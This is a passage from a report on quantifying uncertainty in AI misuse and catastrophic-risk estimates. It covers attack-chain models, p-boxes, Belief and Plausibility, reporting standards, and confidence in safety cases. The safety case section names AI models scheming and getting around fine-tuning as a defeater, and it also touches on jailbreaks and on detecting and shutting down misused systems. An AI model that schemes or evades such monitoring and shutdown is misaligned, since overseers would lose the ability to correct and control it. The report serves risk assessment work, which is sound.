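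The formula may also be wrong for the scenarios the models do include. In the models, each step either succeeds or fails, although a real attacker might steal half the files and still demand a ransom. The models also keep defences fixed while attackers improve, which overstates the risk if defenders adopt AI too.

One critic went further, arguing that correlations matter less than whether the model includes the considerations that could change the answer completely. When attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them, and when losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. The critic argued that experts who estimate the total damage directly can account for these reactions, whereas a fixed multiplication can't.

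The modellers replied that people find narrow questions easier to answer. If experts disagree about a total, nobody knows whether they disagree about the facts or are imagining different attacks. The modellers would like to collect direct estimates of the total as well and use them to check the detailed ones, but so far they have lacked the time and money.

The critic is right that a missing reaction can matter more than any correlation in the model, but some of these reactions are themselves correlations. For example, if the number of attackers rises in proportion to the success rate, the expected number of successes is multiplied by 1 + c², the same factor as for two safeguards with a shared failure rate. The detailed model at least shows where that link is missing.

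### How many trials a small probability needs

Even a perfect model needs a long run to estimate a rare outcome. If the true exceedance probability is q, then N independent trials estimate it with a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{qN}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{qN}}$$

A 10% error requires about 100 exceedances in the simulation (qN ≈ 100). This takes 1,900 trials if the exceedance probability is 5%, about 100,000 if it is 0.1%, and 100 million if it is one in a million. At one in a million, a simulation of a million trials has a 37% chance of containing no exceedances.

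Running 100 million trials is feasible for the five-factor chain, since each trial only multiplies a handful of random numbers, but it is infeasible if each trial requires running a large language model. The number of trials also grows quickly when the analyst separates uncertainty about the parameters from variation in outcomes, because an outer loop draws the parameters and an inner loop simulates many years for each draw. With 10,000 outer draws and 100 million inner trials per draw, the total is a trillion. Murray and colleagues use a single loop and list the two-loop method as a possible extension.

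Dependence makes even the mean hard to estimate. In the chain with a correlation of 0.5, half the expected risk comes from about one trial in 1,600. After a million trials, the standard error of the mean is still 18%.

Importance sampling can reduce these numbers, as it does for rare outputs of language models. Still, heavy computation would be wasted on the far tail of a model whose inputs are PERT distributions, because the chance of a quantity exceeding its fitted maximum is exactly zero, however many trials are run.

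### Probability boxes

An analyst who isn't sure of a distribution can carry a range of distributions through the calculation. A probability box, or p-box, represents this range with two curves, which give the lowest and highest probability that a quantity lies below each value. The true curve can lie anywhere between them.

Suppose the chain's factors are independent and lognormal with mean 1, but the analyst knows only that each coefficient of variation is between 0.5 and 2. The chance that the product exceeds 10 is then between 0.3% and 1.6%, a usefully narrow range. The chance that it exceeds 100 is between one in two million and 0.12%, a range of more than 2,000 to one. A single simulation would not show that the analyst's information supports a limit of 10 but not a limit of 100.

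The chance of exceeding 10 is highest when every factor has a coefficient of variation of about 1.2, so running the model only at the extremes of 0.5 and 2 would have missed part of the box. A coefficient of 0.5 gives the 0.3%, but 2 gives only 1.3%, because wider distributions with the same mean put more of their probability near zero.

*Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues, 2024) applies p-boxes to software that finds and repairs vulnerable code. An AI classifier flags suspicious code, a second program tries to fix it, and a classifier checks the result. Across 2,328 results from 115 publications, classifier recall, the share of vulnerable code caught, ranged from 0.07 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.74.

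For one existing tool, the developers reported a recall of 0.86 and a repair accuracy of 0.44, but tested its two parts separately. After allowing for uncertainty in recall, Mezzi and colleagues found that the combined repair rate could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.47, compared with the reported 0.44.

A fairer starting point for the whole tool is 0.86 × 0.44, or 0.38. By the paper's formula, the combined rate can't exceed 0.44, so the extra 0.03 at the top of the range is presumably random variation in the simulation. The bottom of the range is 0.44 times the worst recall in the literature, which may come from a much weaker classifier than this one. But with that minimum, maximum and mean, the p-box allows up to a 33% chance that recall is 0.2 or lower. A developer who wants a narrower range has to test the classifier on the kind of code it will be used on.

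### Different formulas side by side

A p-box covers uncertainty about distributions, and an analyst who doubts the formula can run the analysis with more than one. Suppose one model requires an AI agent to complete four steps, each with a 10% chance of success, so that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A second model lets the agent skip two of the steps, so that one attempt in 100 succeeds.

Averaging the two results with equal weights gives about 1 in 200. If the weights are meaningful, this is the right number for calculating expected harm, and even a 1% weight on the shortcut doubles the risk from the first model. But neither model gives a risk of 1 in 200, and usually nobody knows the weights. Reporting both results shows that the shortcut matters far more than the exact probability of any step, so the next test should look for it.

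### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026) questions whether probability is the right language for some of these risks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the brief, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, in May. It gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides: one has a star and two are blank. Based on those three, you could put the probability of rolling a star at one third. But all you know is that between one and four of the six sides have a star.

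Lohn calls the one sixth the Belief in a star and the four sixths its Plausibility. Belief measures the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. The gap between them, here one half, is ignorance. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against.

The answers could reveal that a dispute is not about what it seems to be. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%, and differ only in how much evidence they see against a catastrophe and how much they think is unknown. It is unclear whether they do, because nobody asked them.

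Combining experts is harder. Take Lohn's example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe.

- If the rest of each expert's confidence is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%.
- If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule (Dempster's) gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility.
- In the same case, another rule (Yager's), which counts disagreement between the experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

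So the combined Belief varies tenfold depending on choices that can't be settled from the two original numbers. Dependence is a problem here too, because both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, and two people who have read the same papers don't. Lohn offers a different method for such experts, which is closer to averaging. Lohn concedes that the variety of rules and results is an important shortcoming, and that asking for Belief and Plausibility is still an attempt "to quantify the unknowable".

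Lohn acknowledges that ordinary probability often suits cyberattacks, which are frequent enough to produce statistics. The case for using Belief and Plausibility is stronger for catastrophes that have never happened, where they keep a lack of evidence from being mistaken for evidence of safety. They are less useful to a developer who must show that a risk is below a threshold. Suppose an attack has four steps, and the evidence supports a 10% Belief and a 60% Plausibility that each would succeed. If the evidence for each step is independent, the Belief that all four succeed is 1 in 10,000 and the Plausibility is 13%.

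## What an AI risk estimate should report

The same evidence about a four-step attack can support a risk estimate of 1 in 10,000 or 13%, so readers can do little with an estimate unless they know how the analyst reached it. Metrologists have had written guidance since the 1990s on what to report alongside a measured value. AI developers have no equivalent for the risks of their systems, though guidance on AI testing contains parts of one.

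### Rules in metrology and AI testing

According to JCGM, a laboratory reporting a Monte Carlo result would typically give the estimate, its standard uncertainty, the coverage probability and the two ends of the coverage interval, along with any other information a reader needs, such as the kind of interval chosen. JCGM's example is a voltage of 1.024 V with a standard uncertainty of 0.028 V and a shortest 95% interval of 0.983 to 1.088 V. The interval extends 0.064 V above the estimate and 0.041 V below it, and a reader could not infer this asymmetry from the standard uncertainty alone.

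In one skewed distribution that JCGM plots, the shortest 95% interval leaves 4.4% of the probability above its upper end, where an interval with equal tails would leave 2.5%. The effect is larger for the lognormal five-factor chain. Its 95% interval with equal tails runs from 0.005 to 6.8 times the mean, while its shortest one runs from practically zero to 3.8 times the mean. Both are valid 95% intervals, so a developer who wanted a lower upper end could report the shortest one.

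Possolo tells NIST's scientists to give an estimate and to express its uncertainty in at least one of three forms: a standard uncertainty, a coverage region or a full probability distribution. A large sample from the distribution counts as the third form. It would suit a safety case well because a reader with a file of a million simulated risks can look up any percentile, including those the developer did not report. For the inputs, Possolo asks for at least a standard uncertainty for each, and ideally for full distributions with their correlations.

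NIST brought some of this into AI testing in January 2026 with a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2). The guide describes its practices as voluntary and invited comments until 31 March. It was apparently still a draft in July, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) linked to the January version.

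Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft's advice on statistics draws on Possolo's guide. That advice separates the randomness of a model's answers from the choice of questions, as the mixed model does, and warns that the calculated uncertainty may leave out other influences, such as prompt format.

The Princeton researchers, who had tested 14 AI models in more than 500 benchmark runs, asked NIST to go further in the final version and recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the severity of failures as well as the average. With an average failure rate of 30%, the failures could be badly formatted answers or deleted databases. The same rate could also mean that an agent always fails the same three tasks in ten, which a developer can try to fix, or that it fails unpredictably across all tasks.

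None of this covers risk estimates. NIST's draft covers only automated benchmarks. The international network, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, left the interpretation of results out of its guidance. It also left out red-team tests of safeguards, studies of how much AI helps people, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. Those tests and studies would supply most of the factors in a misuse estimate.

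One of these gaps may soon narrow. In November, NIST published a draft on measuring how much AI helps people, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027, and the final version could usefully state that a ratio such as Anthropic's 2.53 needs its own uncertainty interval.

The international network also mentions that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in an appendix to its safety chapter, requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity, which means that test results carry over to real conditions, is the hardest of the three to show for misuse because attackers choose the conditions.

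Current risk management standards fit frontier AI poorly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the main AI standards, ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001, primarily address narrow AI systems. It lists unsolved problems at every stage from planning to mitigation, but omits recording and reporting to keep the survey manageable. The closest precedent for reporting a catastrophic risk is probably the US nuclear regulator's guideline on uncertainty in risk assessments, which includes bounding analyses for whatever a risk model leaves out.

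### A list for AI risk estimates

The table combines these rules with the errors found in the five-factor chain and the measurement problems. "For measurements" means the rule exists in metrology, and applying it to AI risk is a proposal.

| What to report | Why | Existing basis |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity, its time period and its formula | A risk per attempt and a risk per year can differ a thousandfold | JCGM and Possolo, for measurements |
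| The distribution of each input, and who or what supplied it | Medians mistaken for means cut the chain's central estimate by 82% | JCGM and Possolo for the distribution; naming its origin is a proposal |
| How the inputs depend on each other | A correlation of 0.3 between factors multiplies the chain's mean by eight | JCGM and Possolo, for measurements |
| The method, with a Monte Carlo check at the probability claimed | A method that works at 5% can fail badly at 0.1% | JCGM, for measurements in cases of doubt |
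| The mean, the median and several upper percentiles | The chain is below its own mean 82% of the time | JCGM for the mean and an interval; the rest is a proposal |
| For a tail bound, whether the moments are known, approximated or estimated | Only true moments, or ones that err on the safe side, keep the guarantee | Proposal |
| How far the result moves when the main inputs change | A developer can see what to measure next | Metrologists' uncertainty budgets, for the standard uncertainty only |
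| What the interval leaves out | One unmodelled route can outweigh everything in the model | NIST's draft, for benchmark scores |

The existing rules in the table are all guidance, and none binds AI developers. Agencies that write guidance under state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, could use the same list.

JCGM notes that the mean may not be appropriate for every application. Someone calculating expected harm needs the mean, but if developers report it as the only central estimate, readers may take it for a typical value.

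The sensitivity entry needs the most care because the result depends on which limit the developer reports. Suppose research showed that one of the chain's five factors exactly equals its mean. The variance of the product would fall from 31 to 15, and the 0.1% limit would fall from 56 to 43 times the mean. But the 5% limit would rise slightly, from 3.8 to 3.9 times the mean, because a product with less spread also has less of its probability near zero. A developer who reports a 5% limit should therefore test sensitivity on that limit, since an uncertainty budget based on variances would be misleading.

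JCGM's advice on rounding is also worth copying. One or two significant digits are usually enough for a standard uncertainty, and the estimate and the interval should be rounded to the same decimal place. Analysts may want to keep more digits for further calculations. The rule works less well for very skewed risks. If the chain has a mean of 0.01 incidents a year, its standard uncertainty is 0.056 and the lower end of its symmetric 95% interval is 0.00005, which the rule would round to 0.000.

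### Which method to use

JCGM accepts the linear method where an analyst can show that it applies, but showing this will be difficult for a new kind of AI risk. The table below gives more specific rules for AI. Its cutoffs are judgments based on the examples in earlier sections.

| Situation | Method | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| The formula only adds and subtracts | Delta method | The standard uncertainty is exact, but the limit can be wrong if one input with an unusual shape dominates |
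| The formula is curved, but every coefficient of variation is 0.1 or less and no flat point or small denominator is near | Delta method for the standard uncertainty and a rough 5% limit | Rarer limits need Monte Carlo |
| A coefficient of variation is well above 0.1, an estimate is zero, or a denominator is uncertain | Monte Carlo | Every input needs a full distribution |
| The inputs depend on each other | Monte Carlo with joint draws | Repeat it for several strengths of dependence |
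| The analyst trusts the means and variances of independent factors but not their shapes | Exact moments, then Markov's or Cantelli's inequality | The limit may be several times too high |
| A test produced few failures or none | Clopper–Pearson limit or Bayesian interval | It covers only the inputs that the test represents |
| The limit is 0.1% or rarer | Monte Carlo with about 100 exceedances or more | The result is only as good as the assumed tails |

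The second row is strict because even well-measured inputs don't justify using the delta method far out in the tail. If each factor has a coefficient of variation of 0.1, the delta method with a bell curve gives a 5% limit of 1.37 times the mean. A lognormal chain exceeds that limit 6.5% of the time, which is tolerable. But the 0.1% limit is 1.69 times the mean, and the chain exceeds it 0.7% of the time, about seven times as often as intended.

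A distribution-free bound is most useful when it is enough by itself to show that a limit is met. For example, if the mean risk is at most a twentieth of the threshold, Markov's inequality guarantees that the probability of the risk reaching the threshold is at most 5%. There is then no need to argue about whether the risk follows a lognormal or beta distribution, but assumptions about dependence still need to be justified because they can change the mean.

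### A model report for the five-factor chain

Suppose a developer's safety policy allows at most a 5% chance that the expected rate of serious misuse exceeds 0.05 incidents a year. The developer uses the five-factor chain, with a mean of 100 attempts a year and a mean of 10% for each of the four probabilities, so the product of the means is 0.01. The report could be this short:

> R, the expected number of serious misuse incidents per year, equals the number of attempts times four conditional probabilities. The number of incidents in any single year will vary around R. The probability that an attempt gets past the safeguards comes from a red team's results, and a panel of experts estimated the means of the other four factors. Every factor has a lognormal distribution with a coefficient of variation of 1. If the factors are independent, R has a mean of 0.010, a median of 0.002 and a standard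 uncertainty of 0.056. It has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.038 (the 5% limit), a 1% chance of exceeding 0.134 and a 3.6% chance of exceeding the threshold of 0.05. If the logarithms of every two factors have a correlation of 0.1, the mean is 0.020 and the chance of exceeding the threshold is 6.5%. With a correlation of 0.3, these figures are 0.080 and 11%. R meets the policy only if the correlation is below about 0.05. The limits come from the exact formula for a product of lognormal factors, and a simulation with a million trials reproduces the 5% limit with a random error of about 0.00015. With the same means and independent factors but no assumption about shape, Markov's inequality gives a 5% limit of 0.20. Fixing any one factor at its mean would hardly change the 5% limit, while evidence about correlation would change it far more. These figures leave out attacks that skip a step, unmodelled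 routes and any jailbreak published after the tests. The lognormal shape also gives each probability a 0.07% chance of exceeding 100%, which is impossible, so the developer does not give a 0.1% limit.

A one-line report using the delta method and a bell curve would have looked better, with a mean of 0.010 and a 5% limit of 0.047. That limit is just under the threshold, so the developer could have declared that the system passed. Even the correct 3.6% would be misleading alone, because a correlation of only 0.05 would eliminate the margin.

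The developer in this example shouldn't claim to have met the policy. A single public jailbreak could link several factors, so a correlation below 0.05 would be hard to defend. The developer should look for evidence on whether the factors move together before refining the experts' estimate of any single factor.

### Confidence in the argument itself

The model report gives the uncertainty about a rate, assuming that the argument around it is sound. A decision-maker also has to judge that assumption. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecast. A prediction of sun is a claim about tomorrow, while the forecaster's record of being right 19 times out of 20 indicates how far to trust such claims.

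They tried to quantify this second kind of confidence using Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that Bloomfield and Rushby describe. An analyst first checks that the argument is logically sound, then searches for "defeaters", which are doubts that would undermine a claim if they were true. After both steps, the analyst assigns probabilities to the lowest claims and combines them upwards.

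Barrett and colleagues applied this to a small part of a published safety case template about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. For this to happen, monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within five days, and the company must shut the system down within one more. Counting the supporting assumptions, the argument has seven components. The researchers gave these components illustrative confidences between 60% and 90% and combined them in two ways.

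- The product method multiplies all seven, which gives a confidence of about 17%.
- The sum-of-doubts method adds up the seven doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. The doubts here add up to 150%, so the result is negative and the researchers round it up to zero.

They calculated that each component would need a confidence of about 99.3% for the whole fragment to reach 95%. A real safety case is much larger, and ten independent fragments with 95% confidence each would together reach only about 60%.

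The sum of doubts is valid however the claims depend on each other, because the chance that at least one component fails cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing. Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume independent claims, but only the product method does. The sum of doubts gives a worst-case bound, much like the Fréchet limits for two safeguards. In the best case, the components tend to hold together, and the confidence equals that of the weakest one, 60%. The illustrative figures are therefore compatible with any confidence from 0 to 60%, and the 17% depends entirely on independence. Barrett and colleagues doubt that assumption, since the monitoring and the shutdown may depend on the same budget and the same people.

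Both methods can also score a careful case with many small steps worse than a sloppy one with a few large steps, because each extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby allow analysts to adjust the result by hand to compensate, but two analysts would probably adjust it differently. They recommend using these probabilities mainly for less critical systems, and a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe is not in that category.

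Barrett and colleagues estimated the probabilities at the bottom by adapting the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, playing 40 different roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies went through up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 points. The final figure gave more weight to the copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

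On 100 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, this panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. The researchers then asked it about eight defeaters in the cyber safety case. It gave seven of them probabilities of 62% to 73%, including the worry that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. It gave the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, only 19%. Across ten repetitions of the whole procedure, the estimates typically differed by 4 to 7 percentage points.

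That consistency lets an outsider rerun the procedure and get nearly the same answer. But the 4 to 7 points only measure how much the results vary, and the procedure could be consistently wrong. Fifty copies of one model were trained on the same data and are likely to share its mistakes, whatever roles they are given. The panel also tended not to give extreme probabilities, so its estimates for very unlikely events may be poor.

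Dependence between the defeaters also matters. Under the eight estimates, the chance that none of the defeaters is true is about 1 in 3,700 if they are independent, but could be as high as 27% if they tend to be true or false together. Both figures apply to the unfinished case, and Barrett and colleagues expect that more work would remove or weaken most of the defeaters.

Their results are a strong objection to summarising a whole safety case in one probability, but a weaker one to a list like the one above, which asks for a range of values for a defined quantity. Barrett and colleagues also point to a way of separating the two. A developer can claim that a system "does not pose any cyber-risk", which is hard to believe with much confidence, or that the chance of losses above a stated amount is no more than a stated percentage. The second claim is more modest and easier to support. Bloomfield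 and Rushby suggest that anyone who wants to argue for a probability should include it in the claim and build the case to justify it.

Doubt about the argument still limits what the number can show. Suppose a reader is 95% confident that an argument is sound, and a sound argument would mean that the risk has a 0.1% chance of exceeding some limit. If the argument is unsound, the chance could be anything up to 100%. The reader can then be sure only that the overall chance is at most

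$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 100\% \approx 5.1\%$$

The same calculation for a 5% limit gives 9.75%. In the lognormal chain, moving from a 5% limit to a 0.1% limit raises it from 3.8 to 56 times the mean but improves this reader's guarantee only from 9.75% to 5.1%. A developer who wants credit for a 0.1% limit has to make people more than 99.9% confident in the argument, and the seven-component example suggests how difficult that would be.

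### What Barrett and colleagues propose

Despite these difficulties, Barrett and colleagues recommend assessing confidence in this way as AI becomes more capable, because the process exposes weak points even when the final number isn't credible. They know of no standard guidelines for how frontier AI developers should do this and would like someone to write them.

They also want people from outside the company to attack the safety case. A team that writes a case for its own system wants the case to succeed, which may affect how it chooses tests or interprets results. The researchers suggest reviews by the team itself, then by colleagues who didn't work on the case, and finally by outsiders. They mention an outside review that found a missile defence system was vulnerable to accidental launch. If the developer publishes the formula and distributions, reviewers could similarly test a risk estimate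 by rerunning the model with their own correlations and input ranges.

To decide which defeater to investigate first, the researchers add the probability that it is true to the increase in overall confidence from refuting it, then divide the sum by the effort required. In their example, the defeater about slow detection scores 1.38 and the one about shutdown scores 0.85, so a team would start with slow detection. A weakness of the formula is that the increase in confidence barely affects the ranking, because it is only 3 to 8 points for either defeater, while the probabilities are 65% and 75%. The researchers advise testing different weights. Multiplying the probability by the increase, instead of adding them, would also fix this, and it gives the same order here.

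For executives, they recommend a diagram that shows side by side the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. They also advise stating the chance of harm rather than the chance of avoiding it, since people may take a risk more readily when they hear "90% safe". The model report follows that advice by giving a 3.6% chance of exceeding the threshold.

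### False precision and cost

A figure such as 3.6% can suggest far more precision than any knowledge of future attackers could justify, particularly for rare events. Printing the result for three correlations rightly makes the figure look less certain. A rating of "very low" would also rest on a guess about the attackers, but readers couldn't see that guess.

A related worry is that the uncertainty of an input is itself uncertain, as is the uncertainty of that uncertainty, and so on forever. Possolo discusses this for the average of a few measurements, where the standard deviation is itself a rough estimate. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a t-distribution accounts for all the layers at once. An analyst can often do the same for a risk by giving the doubtful parameter its own distribution and simulating it with the rest of the model. This can't be done for a danger that nobody has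 thought of, so the list has a separate entry for what the interval leaves out.

The scientific disagreement that Ziosi and colleagues describe is a better reason for caution. If experts don't agree on how an AI system could cause a catastrophe, the developer can report a separate result for each view, as with rival formulas. Alternatively, it can leave out the number and explain that the evidence doesn't support a limit, which is more useful than calculating one from invented inputs.

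Time and expense are a stronger objection to gathering the inputs than to running the calculation. Simulating the chain is quick, but asking experts is slow, as the cyber-risk modellers found. Repeated tests are also expensive. The Princeton researchers ran every task five times to measure consistency, and the international network treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

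The effort put into a risk estimate should depend on how close the result is to the threshold. If a bound based on a defensible mean already puts the risk well below the threshold, a developer can report the bound, its assumptions and what it leaves out, and skip the expert panel. If a small correlation can reverse the decision, as in the model report, the extra work is worth doing.
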